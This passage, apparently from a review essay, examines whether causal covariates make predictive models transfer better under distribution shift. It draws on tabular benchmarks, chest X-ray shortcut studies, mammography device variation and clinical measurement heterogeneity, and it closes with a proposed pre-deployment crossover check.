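The full set of covariates gave the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. The arguably causal set matched or beat the smaller set of clear causes in every task. In seven tasks, the models that used only the clear causes did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

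The size of the advantage varied widely. Nastl and Hardt plot the diabetes results on a scale of about 87% to 88% for the training environments and 82.5% to 83.5% for the new one, so moving to a new group reduced accuracy more than any choice of covariates did. The scale for the new environment runs from about 95% to 96% for unemployment and from 60% to 80% for income.

Five tasks had anti-causal covariates. On their own, these covariates predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Surprisingly, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Similarly, in the three-variable system, a predictor that uses only the effect loses accuracy when someone intervenes on the cause, but the best predictor that combines the cause and the effect loses none.

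Methods that search for causes or invariance did not help either. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, the causal training methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. One classical search algorithm did so in four of 14 tasks, and another in one of 14. One of these algorithms selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

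Some of the hand-made labels are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also removed covariates from the causal set one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of the reduced or random sets beat the full set. The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and all of them left out the skill each question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exceptions are not evidence in favour of causal covariates. Trying 500 random subsets can't rule out better ones, since the 23 covariates in the income task alone have more than eight million possible subsets.

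### A smaller loss is not the same as higher accuracy

A model can lose less accuracy than another in a new population and still be less accurate there. For example, a rule that predicts survival for every patient is equally accurate at two hospitals with the same death rate, but it never identifies a patient who will die. Likewise, in the three-variable system with noise of variance 1 on X2, the causal predictor is more stable than least squares but has a larger error.

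According to the theory of invariance, a causal model's error should be stable under any intervention on the covariates, but it should be the lowest only when interventions are strong. The theory therefore predicts the accuracy lost in transfer more directly than accuracy itself, so Nastl and Hardt compared these losses too. Models trained on the full set lost significantly less accuracy than those trained on the causal set in seven tasks. The causal set's models lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority label. The losses for the full set and the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

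Accuracy can fall in a new population even when every causal relation stays the same, so a loss of accuracy is an imperfect test of invariance. Suppose a model uses the true probability of the outcome for every patient, and predicts correctly for 95% of one group and 70% of another. If the first group makes up 80% of the training patients but only 20% of the new ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 75% because the new population contains more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

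Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings contradict the theory. In their own simulations, causal covariates became the best choice only under a strong shift. They conclude that real tabular data rarely meet the theory's assumptions, one of which is that causes have the same effects everywhere. They give the counterexample of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

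They also suggest why the full set does well. Under covariate shift, where environments differ only in how often each combination of covariates occurs, the best classifier for one environment is the best for all. This explanation doesn't cover other kinds of shift. Kostin and colleagues give two other reasons why standard training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't reveal which covariates are invariant, and even the invariant covariates may predict poorly where the model will be used.

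### Were the chosen causes stable?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where the full set of covariates had the largest advantage. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of concept shift, a change in the relation between covariates and outcome. In these plots, many covariates labelled causal had some of the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the insurance task, while many non-causal covariates had little or none.

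Machlanski and colleagues infer that some of the labels are wrong or that hidden confounders are present. If the plots treat each covariate separately, a shift in the relation between one cause and the outcome can also come from a change in another recorded cause. Suppose age and schooling both raise income, and people in one region have more schooling. Average income at each age will be higher in that region even if age and schooling have the same effects everywhere.

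They also ran a simulation in which the outcome is y = ax + s(bᵀr) + noise, where x is the causal covariate, r is a group of non-causal covariates, and s is 1 during training. When s stayed at 1 at test time, the model that used all the covariates did better than the model that used only x. When s changed to −1, which reverses the relation between r and the outcome, the model that used only x did better.

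Let B be the variance of bᵀr. If x and r are independent with mean zero and the noise has variance 1, the causal model's risk at a given s is 1 + s²B, because it omits r's contribution. The full model's risk is 1 + (1 − s)²B, because it learned that contribution at s = 1. The table shows both risks for B = 1.

| Value of s in the test | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk using x only | 2 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
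| Risk using x and r | 1 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

The risks are equal at s = 1/2, so the causal model has the lower risk once the non-causal relation loses more than half of its strength, even if the relation does not reverse.

The simulation shows that stable covariates are useful, but not that they are the causes. Since r appears in the equation that generates the outcome, it would be a cause in a structural causal model, and changing s would be target drift. Leaving out r helps because its relation to the outcome is unstable, whether or not that relation is causal.

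The re-examination shows that these tasks are a poor test of the invariance theorem, which assumes a stable relation between the causes and the outcome. But the practical result still holds. Nastl and Hardt chose their causes with expert help, as a careful user of a causal method would, and those covariates did not transfer better.

### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues accept the result and try to explain it by arguing that hidden confounders are common in such data and often differ between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and the use of food stamps. When an unrecorded factor like this changes, the recorded causes no longer predict the outcome in a stable way.

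When a factor is missing from the data, extra covariates can help as proxies for it, even if they don't cause the outcome. For example, the number of empty shops near a household does not cause a food-stamp claim, but it reflects the state of the local economy.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such shifts in eight TableShift tasks by estimating mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between environment and covariates ranged from 0.02 for diabetes to 0.31 for ASSISTments. The mutual information between environment and outcome ranged from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.41 for public health insurance.

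They also estimated concept shift, the information that the environment adds about the outcome once the covariates are known. Seven of the eight estimates in their 2025 preprint are about 2, which cannot be right because a yes/no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information. The chain rule for mutual information gives another estimate from the other published figures, which is the shift in the outcome plus the shift in the covariates given the outcome, minus the shift in the covariates. If those figures are sound, concept shift was about 0.02 for unemployment and 0.42 for public health insurance, one of the three tasks where the full set had its largest advantage.

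Hidden confounding would shift all of these quantities, but so would a change in the outcome's equation combined with a separate change in the covariates. The estimates are therefore consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for possible confounders in several datasets. Its suggestions are plausible, but they do not show that any of these confounders mattered.

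Their accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that adding every covariate helps. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments, using Nastl and Hardt's sets of covariates. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst-performing group, and VREx penalises differences in risk between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
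| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, adding the arguably causal covariates raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding the rest raised it by only 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the rest lowered accuracy slightly. So most of the gain came from covariates that may well be causes. These are averages over five random choices of settings, so Nastl and Hardt's tuned models are a better guide to what each set of covariates can achieve.

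Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem for cases with a hidden confounder. According to the theorem, the information in a model's predictions equals the information its features carry about the outcome within each environment, minus what the model fails to use. They conclude that models should learn a different relation for each environment.

When the covariates cause the outcome, the proof requires that the covariates give at least as much information about the environment after we learn the outcome as before. This condition fails, for example, when two states differ so much in the confounder that either the covariate or the outcome alone identifies the state, because the covariate then adds no information about the state once we know the outcome. The theorem is therefore not true in general, but the argument for proxies does not depend on it.

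In a simulation where the environments differed only through the confounder, adding more proxies for it reduced the prediction error. This is the most favourable case for proxies. If the proxies themselves become noisier, the trade-off that Zuo and Wang describe applies, and dropping them may be better. Hidden confounding can therefore explain why the full feature set predicts more accurately, but that advantage may not persist after the next shift.

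### Do the benchmarks disturb the right correlations?

A benchmark can't reveal that a model relies on a non-causal correlation if that correlation is just as useful in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition that the correlation must reverse in the new environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. This resembles Machlanski and colleagues' simulation, where the full model loses once s falls below 1/2.

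When the conditions hold, the models that are most accurate in training no longer tend to be the most accurate elsewhere. If the same models do tend to be the most accurate in both settings, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, Salaudeen and colleagues take it as a sign that the benchmark is unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious correlations. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited showed this pattern.

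Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could do well on similar images but miss patients who had not yet been treated. A benchmark of images from new hospitals would not expose this problem if those images were also taken after treatment.

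An average over a whole test set can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of cases in which models with higher training accuracy did worse. They found coherent groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. A search like this will always find some such cases by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for groups this large with recognisable content.

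Together, these results show that high accuracy on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that a model ignores non-causal correlations. They do not show how often harmful shifts occur in practice. If researchers keep only benchmarks where relying on such correlations does harm, standard training will look worse on them. The audit that Stanford HAI describes also covered images and online comments rather than tables, so it gives reason to doubt Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks but did not test them.

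Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of providing real datasets where those methods succeed. They name some candidates, including predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system. Salaudeen and colleagues list the few existing benchmarks that meet their conditions and suggest building others from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

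### Two comparisons in intensive care

Shen and colleagues tested how well DRIG transfers from one hospital database to another. The models used 31 clinical and demographic covariates to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The researchers trained them on 784 observations from four US regions and tested them on 67 from a Boston hospital in the second database. DRIG had clearly lower error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on least squares fitted to the pooled data.

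The test set has only 67 patients. If prediction errors are roughly normal, the standard error of the mean squared error is about 17% of its value. Comparing the methods on the same patients removes some of this uncertainty, but all the patients come from one hospital, so the result only shows how well the methods transfer to that hospital. The training data also violated DRIG's assumption that one environment is less disturbed than the others. DRIG's success here suggests that it can tolerate some violation, but with one test environment it could also be luck.

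*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) tests a model restricted to causes, which Shen and colleagues did not. The model, a network called cDEEP, uses only the covariates that a causal search identifies as direct causes. The tests included training on earlier patients and predicting outcomes for patients admitted after 2014. A version fine-tuned on all the covariates did better than the original on data from new environments. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt, although the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

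### The size and type of natural shifts

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, estimate the size of a natural shift by pairing training cases with test cases so that the paired covariates are as similar as possible overall. The average distance between paired covariates measures covariate shift, and the average difference between paired outcomes measures concept shift. They prove that, for models and loss functions that do not change too steeply, the test error is at most the training error plus a multiple of each shift.

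Chen and Xia applied the method to a competition to predict the heat stability of mutated enzymes. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families, then estimated the shift from those families to each of 120 others. Concept shift was large, and they conclude that it caused the network's failures on unseen families. Concept shift can also harm a causal model.

Their estimate of concept shift also includes ordinary noise in the outcomes. Suppose nothing changes between two environments and the outcome has normal noise of variance 1. Two cases with identical covariates will still have outcomes that differ by 1.13 on average, and the estimate counts this difference as concept shift. Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on this excess that depends on how unpredictable the outcome is, so the estimate is most reliable when the covariates almost completely determine the outcome.

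*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight tasks that involve filling in fields in business records, such as payment terms. It attributes the shift mainly to covariate shift in four tasks and to a mixture of covariate and concept shift in the other four. Covariates' distributions differed between training and test data by an average of 0.50 in five tasks and 0.86 in three, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each task, this average equals the share of covariates that differed significantly. That would happen if some covariates, perhaps dates or serial numbers, had no overlap between training and test data while the others hardly changed.

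Test accuracy was higher than validation accuracy in six of the eight tasks, in one case by 63.4 percentage points. According to the study, accuracy can rise when the most common classes make up more of the test data. A large shift in the inputs need not reduce accuracy, so the change in accuracy is a poor measure of its size.

### One point on the error curve

Testing a predictor from one hospital at another gives only one point on the curve of error against perturbation size, as a single gene knockdown does. Researchers don't choose the size of the shift and usually can't measure it well. Adding hospitals gives more points, but the shifts may differ in type as well as size, so the points may not lie on a single curve.

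Nastl and Hardt's results therefore show that, under the shifts they tested, predictors using all covariates usually did better than those using only causal features, but not how close any task was to its crossover point. Half of the 16 tasks come from three data sources, so the tasks are not independent samples of natural shifts. The results are still useful evidence about typical shifts between populations in health and social data, but much weaker evidence about rare, severe changes, which such datasets may not contain.

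A mixture of changes can also hide a weakness. Suppose that in the three-variable system, noise of variance 4 enters the effect, X2, and measurement noise of variance 1 enters the cause, X1.

| Change after training | Causal predictor's risk | Least squares' risk |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 4 on X2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus measurement noise of variance 1 on X1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| The same noise on X2, plus extra variance of 1 in the outcome's own noise | 2 | 1.75 |

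In the first row, the causal predictor has lower risk than the predictor that uses all the covariates; in the other two, it has higher risk. A researcher who saw only the risks in the second or third row would conclude that the full set of covariates transfers better, which is true for that environment. But the researcher could not tell from those risks which of the two mixtures had occurred, or that noise on X2 alone would have reversed the ranking.

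Researchers could separate these effects by artificially perturbing natural datasets. In the diabetes task, for example, they could randomly change a growing share of the recorded diagnoses of high blood pressure, an effect of diabetes, and compare the full and causal feature sets at each step. This would show how much noise in that one covariate, added to the real difference between populations, it takes before the causal set becomes more accurate.

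## Deployed systems: predictors whose measurement changes after training

Even a model that stays in one clinic can lose accuracy, for example when the clinic buys a new machine or starts asking patients for their weight instead of weighing them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists common reasons why measurements vary in medicine, including assay kits from different manufacturers, the timing of a blood pressure reading, the observer's judgement, and local habits in ordering tests.

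Medical statisticians call such differences between training and use "predictor measurement heterogeneity". *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) describes them with the equation W = ψ + θX + ε, where X is the more precise measurement and W the less precise one. A scale that always reads 1 kg too high has ψ = 1. If heavier people understate their weight by more, θ is below 1. The term ε is random noise.

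Measurement errors can also depend on the outcome. Once doctors know that a model uses body weight, they might weigh the patients they suspect of being ill and ask the others what they weigh. Introducing a model can therefore change the quality of its inputs.

### Simulated changes in measurement

Clinical studies usually report discrimination and calibration separately. The c-statistic, also called the AUC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close to the average.

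Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 combinations of how predictors are measured in training and in later use. For each combination, they fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 people and tested it on new samples of the same size, repeating the test 10,000 times. In the simplest version, the outcome depends on one predictor with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. The table averages over these error levels.

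| Measurement after training | C-statistic in training | C-statistic afterwards | Calibration slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally precise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Less precise | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

Because about half of the simulated people had the outcome, a slope of 0.38 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 70%. A better instrument improves the ranking of patients but also makes the predicted risks inaccurate. With a slope of 3.11, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to an actual risk of about 78%.

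Roughly, the c-statistic reflects lost information and the calibration slope reflects outdated weights. Luijken and colleagues compared an unchanged model with one refitted on the new measurements. The c-statistics of both models changed in much the same way, but only the refitted model had a slope of 1. With a single predictor, refitting cannot improve the ranking because it only rescales the predictions. In the linear case, the unchanged model's calibration slope equals the variance of the recorded predictor in training divided by its variance in use. If the true values have variance 1 and the error's standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the recorded variance rises from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4.

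The simulated outcome depends only on the predictors, so these models use only causes, and they still lose accuracy. Predictors that are effects of the outcome are just as vulnerable. *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of D-dimer, a blood marker that rises when clots form, in patients with a suspected deep vein clot. Noisier readings lower the expected AUC, but a constant error does not if it is the same in patients with and without a clot.

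*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) describes a later simulation of models that predict when an event will happen. Again the only predictor was a cause. Across all the changes in measurement, the AUC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58, and an index of overall accuracy fell from 0.17 to as low as −0.17. A negative index means that giving everyone the average risk would have been more accurate. A causal predictor can therefore have a crossover point too, here with a model that uses no covariates.

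### Nine changes in clinical data

In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) examined nine changes in how a predictor was measured, using data from real patients that contained both versions of the measurement. They fitted a model with one version and tested it with the other in the same patient population. The models predicted whether an ovarian mass was malignant (5,914 women), whether a patient with bowel cancer carried a mutation for Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk (19,866 patients), and whether an early pregnancy was in the womb (75 patients). The second column below converts the models' calibration intercepts into odds ratios, so 0.5 means the actual odds were about half the predicted odds.

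| Change after training | Actual odds relative to predicted | Calibration slope | Change in c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tumour diameter instead of maximum | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Diameter of solid part no longer capped at 50 mm | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Blood-flow score of 1 or 4 only, instead of 1 to 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | −0.008 |
| Bowel cancer recorded for close relatives only | 1.51 | 1.05 | −0.007 |
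| Pregnancy hormone from urine instead of blood | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.080 |
| Pregnancy hormone from blood instead of urine | 4.18 | 1.67 | +0.083 |
| Different kit for the blood test | 1.05 | 1.01 | +0.013 |

Most of these changes barely affected the ranking of patients, but several made the predicted risks clearly wrong. After staff changed how they recorded family history, the model understated the odds of a mutation by about a third, and a hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would have missed the change.

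The 50 mm cap was applied during data preparation, so a hospital could easily forget it when installing the model. Refitting would repair nearly all of the damage, because a model trained on uncapped diameters ranked patients just as well. Refitting would help less after the switch from blood to urine. A model trained and tested on urine had a c-statistic of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for blood, so refitting could correct the predicted risks but not recover the lost information. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 pregnancies, and the 95% interval for the slope of 0.50 runs from 0.22 to 0.91.

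### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Some models fail in new hospitals because they relied on features that are not signs of the disease. In an early example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network of hospitals.

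A separate network identified the hospital system an image came from with over 99.9% accuracy for both training sources. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were one clue, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. The hospital was useful for predicting pneumonia because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

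The AUC of 0.931 overstated the model's skill. AUC is computed over pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and in roughly three quarters of these pairs the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Within the two sources taken separately, the model's AUC was 0.805 and 0.733, and its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no lower than either. Most of the apparent fall came from losing the easy comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

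Zech and colleagues then tested whether relying on the hospital did any harm. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the two.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
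| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital was correlated with pneumonia in the training data, the better the models did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The Indiana test set was the same each time and nobody added noise to the images, so the decline points to a correlation that didn't hold in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Differences between the patients in each dataset probably affected the original comparison as well. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The criteria for labeling an image as pneumonia were also looser at Mount Sinai.

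In 2020, researchers repeated the mistake in a more extreme form with COVID-19, training several published models on one collection of images in which everyone had the disease and another in which nobody did. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

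DeGrave and colleagues also tested what the models had relied on. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The gap remained when they counted a test image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of the disease did not explain the failure, and a broken correlation is again the best explanation.

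External tests can miss shortcuts, such as chest tubes in images of collapsed lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray beam's direction in both datasets, and either might be related to COVID-19 in both places. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists other documented shortcuts, including a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

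Both X-ray studies tested research models rather than products in clinical use.

### Breast screening in 2026

Recent studies of breast screening cover commercial or near-commercial systems. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial program to 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. Its performance varied considerably between devices. They compared a single threshold for all three devices with a separate threshold for each. The data contained only 130 cancers, about 43 per device on average, so chance may account for part of the variation.

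A threshold can fail even when a new device only adds a constant to every score. Suppose healthy women's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the program flags scores more than 1.6 above their mean. It then flags 5.5% of healthy women. If a new device raises every score by 0.5, the program flags 13.6% of them. False alarms more than double, even though the AUC on that device is unchanged.

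*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). When researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the distribution had shifted. The need to recalibrate does not by itself show whether the equipment, the image processing or the women had changed.

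In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) used images of a standard test object to identify differences in how mammography machines acquire and process images. British screening units take these test images for routine quality control. An audit like this does not measure the accuracy of any AI system, but it can show which changes a developer should test for.

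### Covariates that a diagnostic model should keep

Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) argue in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that giving a diagnostic model only the image, a natural response to the X-ray failures, can make it less robust. They consider a disease Y that affects a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a background covariate V, such as age, that affects both. Age is one of the causes of heart disease rather than a sign of it.

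If only the age distribution changes, the risk for a patient of a given age with a given ECG stays the same, but the average risk for everyone with that ECG changes because it depends on what proportion of them are old. For example, suppose a disease affects 10% of younger people and 40% of older people. A blood marker is normal in 20% of ill patients of any age, 90% of healthy younger people and 70% of healthy older people. The table shows the risk of disease when the marker is normal.

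| Share of older patients | Younger patients | Older patients | Everyone with a normal marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 16% | 13.9% |

A model trained on the first population without age would predict a risk of about 5% for everyone with a normal marker. In the second population it would understate the average risk almost threefold. A model that used age would still be right. Likewise, in the three-variable system, intervention noise on the cause harmed the predictor that used only the effect but did not harm least squares.

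*Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2023) found a similar contrast when it compared models before and after an intervention on age. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew by about 0.30 for logistic regression on effects of the outcome, but by only about 0.009 for logistic regression on its causes.

Adding a background covariate can also make a model less accurate. Suppose V is the type of scanner, and ill patients tend to get the portable one because they can't leave the ward. A model that includes V learns to associate portable scanners with disease. But the scanner does not cause the disease, and the association won't hold at another hospital that may use portable scanners for everyone. In simulations of this kind of shift, Blaas and colleagues found that neither including V nor leaving it out was reliably better. They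 suggest checking whether the rate of disease at each value of V is the same as in training, if data from the new hospital are available.

The benefit of including V also varies. In one simulation where V caused the disease, V was 1 for 40% of the training patients. When that share rose above 80%, the model without V did worse than guessing, while the model with V stayed as accurate as possible. In another simulation, including V made almost no difference.

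Blaas and colleagues also tried the idea on 21,837 ECG recordings, raising the over-74 share of test recordings from 25% to as much as 90%. Including age gave small gains for some diagnoses but no consistent improvement overall. They changed the test set only by selecting on age, so the rate of disease at each age stayed almost constant. Those rates might change in a real move to an older population.

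The argument also assumes that V is measured correctly. This assumption rarely causes problems for age, but it might for body mass index (BMI), since any new errors in BMI also affect the predictions of a model that relies on it.

### A check before deployment

Luijken and colleagues (2022) propose a seven-step analysis for anticipating such errors. A researcher states how the model will be used, compares the planned measurements with those in the validation data, and picks one covariate whose measurement will differ. The researcher then writes an equation for the difference, looks up plausible sizes in published studies, simulates the effect on the model, and reports the result.

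Luijken and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within six years, using data from 15,464 people whose BMI staff had probably measured directly. They supposed a clinic would use self-reported height and weight instead. Based on published comparisons, they assumed an offset between −1 and 0, a multiplier between 0.9 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5. The ranking of patients hardly changed. In extreme cases the model overstated the average risk by about 1.5 times, which is surprising because the assumed errors mostly lower BMI. Since the average predicted risk was only about 1%, they thought few clinical decisions would change.

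Adding a comparison with simpler models turns this analysis into a search for the crossover point:

1. List the plausible changes to each covariate, such as noise, a constant offset, a missing cap or a coarser scale. Repeat readings, published comparisons and equipment audits can suggest how large they might be.
2. Fit the full model and several restricted models, each without one or more covariates whose measurement might change. Include a model that uses only causes if the causes are known.
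3. Apply each change to held-out data in steps, from zero to beyond the largest plausible size, without refitting the models. Average the results over several random draws.
4. Plot every model's error and calibration against the size of the change, and find where the full model becomes worse than a restricted one.
5. Once the model is in use, estimate how large the changes really are and compare them with the crossover points.

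The most useful restricted model is sometimes a non-causal one. In the three-variable system, measurement noise of variance v on either covariate raises the risk of least squares to 0.5 + v/4.

| Measurement noise on | Best model without that covariate | Its risk | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2, the effect | X1 | 1 | 2 |
| X1, the cause | (2/3)X2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Dropping the cause takes less noise to justify than dropping the effect, because the effect alone predicts Y better than the cause alone. If a crossover point lies well beyond any plausible change, the full model is safe from that change. Otherwise, the clinic can standardise the measurement, recalibrate or refit the model, or switch to the restricted model.

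Because images have no separate columns to perturb, researchers can edit the images instead, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *RoentMod* (2026) adds synthetic signs of a chosen disease to a clean chest X-ray. When the researchers added signs of one condition, existing models also gave higher probabilities for other conditions. Some of these increases may be reasonable, because different lung conditions can look alike.

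Monitoring only the spread of a covariate can mislead, because harmful and harmless noise can both increase it, as in Zuo and Wang's simulations. Taking two readings from each of a few patients can separate measurement error from real variation, since a patient's two readings differ only through the error. If the errors are independent, the error variance is half the variance of the difference between the readings, and it can be compared with the old instrument's error variance.

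The steps above can simulate a worse instrument but not a better one, because nobody can directly subtract random noise from recorded data. Luijken and colleagues suggest adapting simulation-extrapolation, which adds increasing amounts of noise and extends the resulting trend back toward less noise. Several covariates may also change together, so testing one at a time can miss their combined effect.

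Measurement error that depends on the outcome also needs a separate test. In the 2019 simulations, making the measurement noisier only in people with the outcome lowered the c-statistic from 0.706 to 0.655, while making it more precise only in those people raised it to 0.730. The model was miscalibrated in both cases.

### Changes that pass on to other variables

The check treats every change as an error in the record, which is reasonable for self-reported BMI. But if people in the area really gain weight, their blood sugar and risk of diabetes will rise too, so a test that changes only the BMI column, by adding 2, doesn't represent them accurately.

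In the three-variable system, this error can go in either direction. The table compares the check's result for noise of variance 4 on X1 with what happens if the variance of X1 itself rises by 4.

| Predictor | Risk without noise | Risk according to the check | Risk if X1 itself changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (2/3)X2 only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Least squares on both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

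The check makes the causal predictor look fragile, even though the real change does not affect it. It also shows no problem with the effect-only predictor, which never uses the X1 column, although the real change would raise that predictor's risk by two thirds.

Someone who knows the causal structure can simulate the change at its source and let it alter the other variables. Another option is to resample real patients, as Blaas and colleagues did with age. Each older patient in their test sets had a real ECG and real diagnoses, so the covariates stayed consistent with one another. But resampling cannot produce values outside the existing data, and it keeps the correlations within each age group. It could not show, for example, what would happen if a new drug lowered everyone's blood pressure without changing the habits that had raised it.
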